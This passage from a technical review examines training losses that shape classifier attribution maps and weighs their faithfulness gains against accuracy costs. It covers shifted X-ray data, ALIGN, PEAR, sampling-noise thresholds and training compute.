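CGC is closer than the clothing losses to the training this reference covers, because it needs no outlines. But it has no completeness term, so it doesn't test whether evidence remains outside the map. It separates the maps of different images, whatever their classes, and doesn't compare the maps of two classes on one image. It does encourage sharpness indirectly, because maps that each cover a few cells usually overlap much less than maps that cover the whole image, so the network can lower the loss by making its maps more compact. The brain-scan results are therefore some evidence that a more concentrated map needn't be more faithful, though the study doesn't measure sharpness.

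### More favourable results without annotations

Jiao and colleagues report much larger gains. Their training targets come from a search that scores regions higher when the classifier gives the predicted class a high probability on the region alone and a low probability on the rest of the image, so it combines sufficiency with a coverage term. They keep a target only if the prediction was confident and correct and the selected area is small, and this area limit adds a preference for sharpness. They then fine-tune the classifier so that, on a transformed image such as a flipped one, the corresponding regions rank first at each step of the search and the search stops at the same point.

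On a vision transformer and a 100-class subset of ImageNet, the insertion score improved by 52.1% and deletion by 62.2%, while accuracy fell by only 0.28 points. These results show that annotation-free losses can improve faithfulness scores. But the search scores regions by the class probability when they are kept and when they are removed, which is almost what insertion and deletion measure. Training the classifier to reproduce the search should therefore improve those scores, much as ID-ExpO improved the scores it trained on. A classifier that needs fewer regions would also do better on both.

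Accuracy on transformed images is a more independent test because it doesn't involve a map. It rose by 0.55 points for a ResNet-50 on the full ImageNet and by 0.33 for another convolutional network. The classifiers may have become slightly more consistent in the evidence they use, but fine-tuning on transformed images can have that effect even without a loss term on the map.

*TriGuard* (2025) tests a sharpness loss that penalises the entropy of the attribution map of a small network trained on MNIST digits. With the penalty, the network's confidence fell faster in the deletion test and rose faster in the insertion test, which the paper presents as confirmation that the maps are more faithful. However, the tests compare two differently trained networks, so these changes may only show that the penalised network relies on fewer pixels. The digits also contain no planted shortcut, so the experiment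 can't show whether the penalty concentrated the network's evidence on the right pixels.

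## The cost in accuracy

Papers that report that an explanation loss did not reduce accuracy usually measure accuracy on new examples from the same source as the training set. Accuracy under a shift, for example on X-rays from another hospital, can move in the opposite direction. Training with an explanation loss also takes more time and memory, which accuracy figures don't measure.

### When the loss is free and when it isn't

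Many classifiers can fit the same data equally well. An explanation loss does not reduce accuracy if one of them has the wanted maps and training finds it. Both toy models give $p(A) = 0.731$ on the toy image, so choosing the one with less overlap does not change the prediction there. A shared shift changes the logit maps without changing the prediction on any image.

The cost is unavoidable if every classifier with the wanted maps has to ignore useful evidence. *From Attribution to Action* includes a lemma to this effect. Let $x_{obj}$ be all the features relevant to the label $y$, and $x_{sub}$ some of them. The errors of the best possible predictions from each then satisfy

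$$E\big[(y - E[y \mid x_{obj}])^2\big] \le E\big[(y - E[y \mid x_{sub}])^2\big]$$

The two sides are equal only if the omitted features would not improve the prediction. A strong sharpness loss therefore reduces accuracy when the evidence is spread out, as in the colour cast example. However, the lemma is about the best possible classifier. A network trained on few images may do better with fewer features, because it has less noise to fit.

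Removing a shortcut also lowers test accuracy if the shortcut still works on the test data. Suppose the grey swatch in Decoy MNIST indicated the digit in the test images too. The ordinary network could keep most of its 99.6% accuracy, while the network that ignores the swatch would stay near 96%. The explanation loss would appear to reduce accuracy by more than three points, even though it had worked as intended.

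### Hiding one patch

Redundant evidence is a less obvious case, because discarding it may not reduce accuracy until part of the input is missing. The table shows what happens to the two toy models when one patch turns black. The correct label is A.

| Hidden patch | First model, logits for A and B | First model, $p(A)$ | Second model, logits for A and B | Second model, $p(A)$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
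| None | 4 and 3 | 0.731 | 4 and 3 | 0.731 |
| 1 | 2 and 1 | 0.731 | 0 and 3 | 0.047 |
| 2 | 3 and 3 | 0.500 | 4 and 3 | 0.731 |
| 3 | 3 and 3 | 0.500 | 4 and 3 | 0.731 |
| 4 | 4 and 2 | 0.881 | 4 and 0 | 0.982 |

With patch 1 hidden, the first model still predicts A (2 against 1), but the second predicts B (0 against 3). The second model has lower losses on both overlap and map entropy, and accuracy on intact images does not reveal this weakness.

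The second model does better than the first when patch 2 or 3 is hidden. If each patch is equally likely to be hidden and ties are broken at random, both models are right 75% of the time. But the second model's average cross-entropy is 0.923, compared with 0.457 for the first, because it gives the wrong class a high probability whenever patch 1 is hidden. Whether concentrated evidence lowers accuracy under a shift therefore depends on which features the shift affects.

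### With and without a planted shortcut

Viviano and colleagues tested their X-ray classifiers on balanced data and on data with a planted shortcut. In the balanced data, neither the hospital nor the direction of the X-ray beam predicts the disease. The ordinary network had an AUC of 0.93 on the balanced hospital task and 0.76 on the balanced beam task. When the shortcut was present in training and reversed in the test, its AUCs were 0.70 and 0.20. The table gives each method's change in AUC relative to the ordinary network in the same condition. The adversarial method trains a second network to tell masked images from intact ones using the classifier's internal features, and trains the classifier to prevent this.

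| Training | Hospital, balanced | Hospital, reversed | Beam, balanced | Beam, reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Masked images | −0.03 | +0.07 | −0.26 | +0.36 |
| ActDiff | −0.30 | +0.03 | −0.16 | +0.48 |
| Adversarial | −0.01 | −0.02 | −0.11 | +0.42 |
| GradMask | +0.01 | +0.04 | −0.01 | +0.29 |
| Ross and colleagues' loss | 0.00 | −0.13 | −0.01 | +0.01 |

Viviano and colleagues conclude that such methods help when there is a shift and hurt when there isn't. But the harm on balanced data comes almost entirely from methods that mask images or constrain internal features. The two gradient penalties reduce performance by at most 0.01. All five methods use a marked region, which was the radiologists' boxes for the beam task and a circle excluding the image's edges for the hospital task.

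Masked training reduced the AUC on the balanced beam task to 0.50, which is chance. One possible reason is that only the images with pneumonia have boxes. If training shuffled every pixel of the healthy images, the network could learn to recognise the shuffling instead of the disease. On the balanced hospital task, ActDiff's results have a standard deviation of 0.20 over ten random starts, so some runs probably failed while others did well.

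Viviano and colleagues chose the loss weights and when to stop training using validation images that had the same reversed shortcut as the test images. Someone who doesn't know about a shortcut can't build such a validation set. The search also allowed loss weights as low as 0.0001, so the gradient penalties may have been harmless on balanced data because their weights were too small to have any effect.

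### ALIGN and natural shifts

ALIGN, the method in *From Attribution to Action*, combines coverage and sharpness terms without annotations. It trains a classifier alongside a small network that outputs a mask $M$ for each image. With $p_y$ as the probability of the correct class, the mask network minimises

$$\big(p_y(M \odot x) - p_y((1-M) \odot x) - 1\big)^2 + \lambda_1 \|M\|_1 + \lambda_2 \cdot \text{roughness}$$

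The first term is lowest when the kept part is enough to identify the class and the rest does not support it. The classifier's loss adds two terms to the cross-entropy. One penalises differences between the classifier's Grad-CAM map and the mask, and the other favours small attributions and consistent maps on blends of two images of the same class.

The area weight $\lambda_1$ is 10, and the first term is always below 4. If $\|M\|_1$ is the average mask value, an empty mask has a lower loss than any mask that covers more than 40% of the image. ALIGN may therefore have to leave out part of a large object, which can lower accuracy according to the lemma. The paper gives this as the likely reason for the cases where ALIGN did worse.

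The experiments use two benchmarks. VLCS has four collections of photographs with the same five classes, and Terra Incognita has photographs from four camera locations with the same ten classes. On held-out images from the collection or location used in training, ALIGN was more accurate than ordinary training in six of eight cases, by 1.4 points on average. The differences ranged from a gain of 5.7 points to a loss of 3.9.

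The claim of a clear advantage under shift holds better for VLCS than for Terra Incognita. On VLCS, ALIGN beat ordinary training in eight of the twelve pairs of training and test collections, with an average gain of 1.3 points. The longer version of *From Attribution to Action* also reports accuracy across camera locations in Terra Incognita, where ALIGN did better in six pairs and worse in six. The average gain there was 0.7 points, but it comes from a single pair in which accuracy rose from 18.8% to 43.0%. Over the other eleven pairs, accuracy fell by 1.5 points on average. AUC, however, rose in eight of the twelve pairs.

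In the same experiments, saliency guided training was less accurate than ordinary training on seven of the eight held-out sets, and by 0.8 points on average over all eight, although Ismail and colleagues had found almost no change on their own datasets. Under a shift, it lost 1.2 points on average on VLCS and gained 2.6 on Terra Incognita, more than ALIGN gained there.

*From Attribution to Action* also argues theoretically for gains under a shift, but one of its lemmas is false. According to the lemma, if the average squared label stays the same, the mean squared error can change by at most four times the change in the classifier's average output. Suppose the labels are 1 and −1, equally common, and the classifier reads them from a watermark that matches the label in training and is reversed in the test. Its average output is 0 in both cases, so by the lemma the error could not change, but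 it rises from 0 to 4. A classifier that ignores the background will still be unaffected when only the background changes, but we need experiments to tell how far ALIGN achieves this.

### Increasing the weight

A single comparison doesn't show how quickly accuracy falls as the explanation loss gets stronger. Schwarzschild, Cembalest and colleagues (2023), in *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem*, traced this relationship for a loss that rewards agreement between two attribution methods. The loss, PEAR (Post hoc Explainer Agreement Regularization), needs no annotations:

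$$L = (1-\lambda)\,L_{CE} - \lambda\big(\mu\, s + (1-\mu)\, p\big)$$

Here $s$ is the correlation between the two maps' rankings of the features, $p$ is the correlation between their scores, and $\mu$ sets the relative weight of $s$ and $p$. (The paper prints a plus sign before the second term, which would reward disagreement.) Raising λ also lowers the weight of the cross-entropy, so at λ = 0.9 the agreement term has nine times its weight.

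Schwarzschild and colleagues trained small networks on three tabular datasets with a loss that encourages plain gradients and Integrated Gradients to agree. On California house prices with λ = 0.5, the two methods agreed on which of two features matters more 96% of the time, up from 87%. Agreement between SmoothGrad and LIME, which the loss didn't include, rose from 56% to 79%. On an electricity dataset, the loss lowered accuracy by less than two percentage points.

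On all three datasets, accuracy fell as agreement between LIME and SHAP rose. Schwarzschild and colleagues call the drop acceptable because the networks stayed more accurate than logistic regression, which people can interpret directly. This is a low standard, since a network could lose most of its advantage over logistic regression and still meet it. They also expect the explanation loss to make the network more linear, because a constant gradient is the simplest way to make the gradient at the input match the average gradient along a path. Accuracy should therefore drop most on data where a linear model does badly.

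Faruqui and Dubey (2026), in *Explanation-Aware Learning for Enhanced Interpretability in Biomedical Imaging*, varied the weight of a loss based on boxes drawn by radiologists. They trained 224 chest X-ray classifiers, covering seven diseases, eight losses (including cross-entropy alone) and four weights from 0.25 to 1. As the weight rose, median test accuracy stayed about the same, but the mean fell slightly and the spread increased. This suggests that most classifiers lost little accuracy and a few lost much more, so someone training a single classifier risks a larger drop in accuracy than the median shows.

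Faruqui and Dubey seem to have run each setting only once, so the spread reflects chance as well as differences between diseases and losses. The weight has no effect on the classifiers trained with cross-entropy alone. If they trained those classifiers four times per disease with different random starts, comparing the runs would show how much accuracy varies by chance.

The measures of the maps also moved in different directions as the weight rose:

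- Coverage, the share of boxes with at least 1% of their area in the top half of the map, fell.
- Top precision, the share of the map's top half that lies inside the boxes, fell.
- Relevance mass inside the boxes rose.

Top precision fell even though the explanation loss is defined as one minus top precision. This is likely because the formula uses an all-or-nothing threshold, which gives no useful gradient. The paper also describes the loss as a penalty on attribution outside the boxes. If the code uses the attribution scores themselves instead of the threshold, training would act on something closer to relevance mass, which did improve. Top precision is also a poor target for small lesions, because if the boxes cover a tenth of the image, at most 20% of the highest-scoring half of the map can lie inside them.

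### Comparing the accuracy figures

Two other methods reportedly lose little accuracy on standard image datasets. In *Towards More Robust Interpretation via Local Gradient Alignment*, Joo, Jeong and colleagues train classifiers whose explanation maps stay the same when the image changes slightly. They penalise both the distance and the angle between the gradients at two nearby images, because shrinking the gradients can reduce the distance without making their directions more similar.

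*Explaining Neural Networks with Reasons* (Hornischer and Leitgeb, 2025) applies a loss to the output neurons instead of to an attribution map. For each digit in MNIST, the loss compares the digit's logit on images of that digit with its logit on other images. Weighting each image in the batch by $e^{\text{logit}}$ multiplies the odds of the digit by some factor, and the neuron's "reason strength" $D$ for its digit is half the log of that factor. If the logit is 2 on every image of the digit and 0 on the others, then $D = 1$. The loss is the sum of $e^{-D}$ over the digits. A second version uses the cosine between the logits and the correct pattern of ones and zeros.

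The table compares these results with those from earlier sections. "None" under guidance means the method uses neither annotations nor learned masks. A dash means the number of runs is unclear.

| Method | Guidance | Dataset | Accuracy without (%) | Accuracy with (%) | Runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Test data like the training data** | | | | | |
| Saliency guided training | None | CIFAR-10 | 92.0 | 91.5 | 5 |
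| Saliency guided training | None | 260 bird species | 96.6 | 96.9 | 5 |
| Saliency guided training | None | VLCS and Terra Incognita, mean of 8 sets | 82.8 | 81.9 | – |
| ALIGN | Learned masks | VLCS and Terra Incognita, mean of 8 sets | 82.8 | 84.2 | – |
| COMET | Learned masks | Nine kinds of object | 91.2 | 94.3 | – |
| COMET | Learned masks | NICO++ | 40.2 | 56.5 | – |
| Noise masking, intact images | Learned masks | CIFAR-100 | 75.0 | 73.8 | – |
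| Classifier that sums its attributions | None | Nine medical datasets, mean | 88.6 | 88.5 | – |
| ICASC | None | CUB, ResNet-50 | 81.7 | 86.2 | – |
| ICASC | None | ImageNet, single crop | 69.5 | 69.9 | – |
| Supervised contrastive loss | None | ImageNet-S50 | 89.2 | 85.9 | 5 |
| Adversarial training, L1, ε = 0.01 | None | ImageNette | 89.0 | 90.5 | – |
| Adversarial training, L1, ε = 0.10 | None | ImageNette | 89.0 | 78.9 | – |
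| CGC | None | Brain MRI | 93.6 | 94.9 | 1 per fold, 5 folds |
| Gradient alignment | None | CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 94.0 | 93.0 | 3 |
| Gradient alignment | None | ImageNet-100 | 79.0 | 78.0 | 3 |
| Reasons loss, first version | None | MNIST | 99.11 | 99.12 | 1 |
| Reasons loss, second version | None | MNIST | 99.11 | 99.05 | 1 |
| **Shifted test data** | | | | | |
| Ross and colleagues' loss | Marked region | Decoy MNIST | 55 | about 96 | – |
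| VisFIS, all four losses | Marked objects | Computer-generated scenes | 36.8 | 43.8 | – |
| ALIGN | Learned masks | VLCS, mean of 12 pairs | 64.6 | 65.9 | – |
| ALIGN | Learned masks | Terra Incognita, mean of 12 pairs | 31.1 | 31.8 | – |

The largest gains under a distribution shift come from methods that use annotations, on tests whose designers knew which shortcut to remove. Without annotations, most changes on ordinary test data are within about 1.5 points, except for strong adversarial training, the contrastive loss, COMET and ICASC's gain on CUB. Adding explanation terms to Attri-Net also barely changed its AUC.

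### What "no loss of accuracy" means

A test set is only a sample, so two equally good classifiers will usually get different scores. If the true accuracy is $a$ and there are $n$ test images, the standard error of the score is

$$\sqrt{\frac{a(1-a)}{n}} = \sqrt{\frac{0.93 \times 0.07}{10{,}000}} = 0.0026$$

for an accuracy of 93% on 10,000 images, or about 0.26 points. For the difference between two classifiers tested on separate samples, one multiplies this by $\sqrt{2}$, which gives 0.36 points. The gap has to exceed about twice that, 0.7 points, before sampling noise becomes an unlikely explanation at the usual 95% level. With only 1,000 test images the threshold is 2.2 points, so a study of that size could easily miss a drop of two points and report no loss.

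The threshold is lower when both classifiers are tested on the same images, because only the images that exactly one of them gets right affect the difference in accuracy. With 300 such images out of 10,000, the threshold is about 0.34 points. Few papers report how many such images there are, although they are easy to count.

On MNIST, the gaps for the two reasons losses amount to one image and six images out of 10,000. Even the larger gap would exceed sampling noise only if there were fewer than ten images that one network got right and the other got wrong. These results give little support to Hornischer and Leitgeb's claim that their first loss defies the general trade-off between accuracy and interpretability, because a network that is already over 99% accurate has little room to improve, and the task may be too easy to reveal a drop in accuracy. The better evidence that this loss helps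 is that accuracy on adversarially altered images rose from 69.9% to 78.6% at one strength of attack and from 27.1% to 44.6% at a greater one. The second version of the loss did not improve this accuracy.

The test sets for ALIGN are much smaller. Terra Incognita has about 11,000 images, and a fifth of them are for testing, or roughly 550 per location. At 78% accuracy, the threshold for separate samples is 4.9 points, and only one of the four changes on held-out images from the same location exceeds it.

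Accuracy also varies between training runs, and sampling noise does not include this variation. If accuracy has a standard deviation of 0.3 points across random starts, the difference between two single runs has a standard deviation of 0.42 points, compared with 0.19 for the difference between two averages of five runs. The number of runs is unclear for most rows in the table, so it is unclear whether variation between runs explains their small gaps.

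### Weak baselines and tuned weights

A gain in accuracy may come from a weak baseline. COMET's large gain on NICO++ was measured against a network trained from random weights, and ICASC's gain on CUB only matched an earlier method for recognising fine-grained classes. Almost any restriction can help a network that overfits, so the comparison should include restrictions unrelated to explanations.

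ALIGN's ablation includes a version in which the target for the Grad-CAM map was the brightness of the image, which has no particular connection with the class. On the photographs in VOC2007, one of the VLCS collections, this version reached 86.90% accuracy, against 86.91% for the learned masks and 85.61% with no target, so the gain there can't be due to the masks finding the right regions. The learned masks did better than brightness on the other seven sets.

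Another version used masks from the Segment Anything Model, a general segmentation network, as targets. *From Attribution to Action* states that external masks improve on having no target, but the segmentation masks lowered accuracy on six of the eight sets, and they did worse than brightness on six. An object outline that doesn't suit the task can therefore lower accuracy even though it looks like a reasonable explanation.

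Choosing the weight by its effect on test accuracy also makes the reported drop in accuracy hard to interpret. Joo and colleagues selected the settings with the most stable gradient maps among those that lowered test accuracy by at most 1%. The drops in their main results range from 0.7 to 1.0 points, so these figures mostly reflect the limit. A stricter limit would have given smaller drops and less stable maps. The results on the clothing benchmark have a similar problem, because λ was chosen on the test images.

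A fairer procedure would choose the weight on separate validation data, give the baseline the same number of tuning attempts, and report accuracy at several weights. If the aim is to remove an unknown shortcut, the validation data must not reveal it.

### Training time and memory

Gradient alignment took 4.1 times as long to train as cross-entropy alone on CIFAR-10 and 4.9 times as long on ImageNet-100, and it used 2.7 and 2.2 times as much memory. The time increases exceed Etmann's estimate of 2 to 2.5 times for a single gradient penalty because the method needs gradients at two images. Joo and colleagues had already made training about 25% faster by using only one random nearby image per step and treating the gradient at the original image as a constant.

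The alternatives tested were often slower. Penalizing the network's estimated curvature multiplied training time by 9 on CIFAR-10 and by 14 on ImageNet-100. A method that searches for the worst nearby image at each step multiplied it by 26 on CIFAR-10 and was not run on ImageNet-100.

The extra memory needed to compute Grad-CAM during training also limits batch size, which is partly why Faruqui and Dubey used batches of 12 X-rays. They used the same size for every loss, which keeps the comparison fair, but a different size might have suited the ordinary classifiers better.

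Tuning the explanation loss by trying five weights with three random starts each, at 4.1 times the usual training time, takes as much computation as about 62 ordinary runs. The same computation could instead train several ordinary networks, and averaging their predictions often improves accuracy. A comparison that allows both methods equal computation could therefore show a larger drop in accuracy from the explanation loss.

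A gradient penalty adds no computation to predictions after training, because it doesn't change the classifier's layers. COMET, however, has to run its selector on every new image before the predictor can label it.
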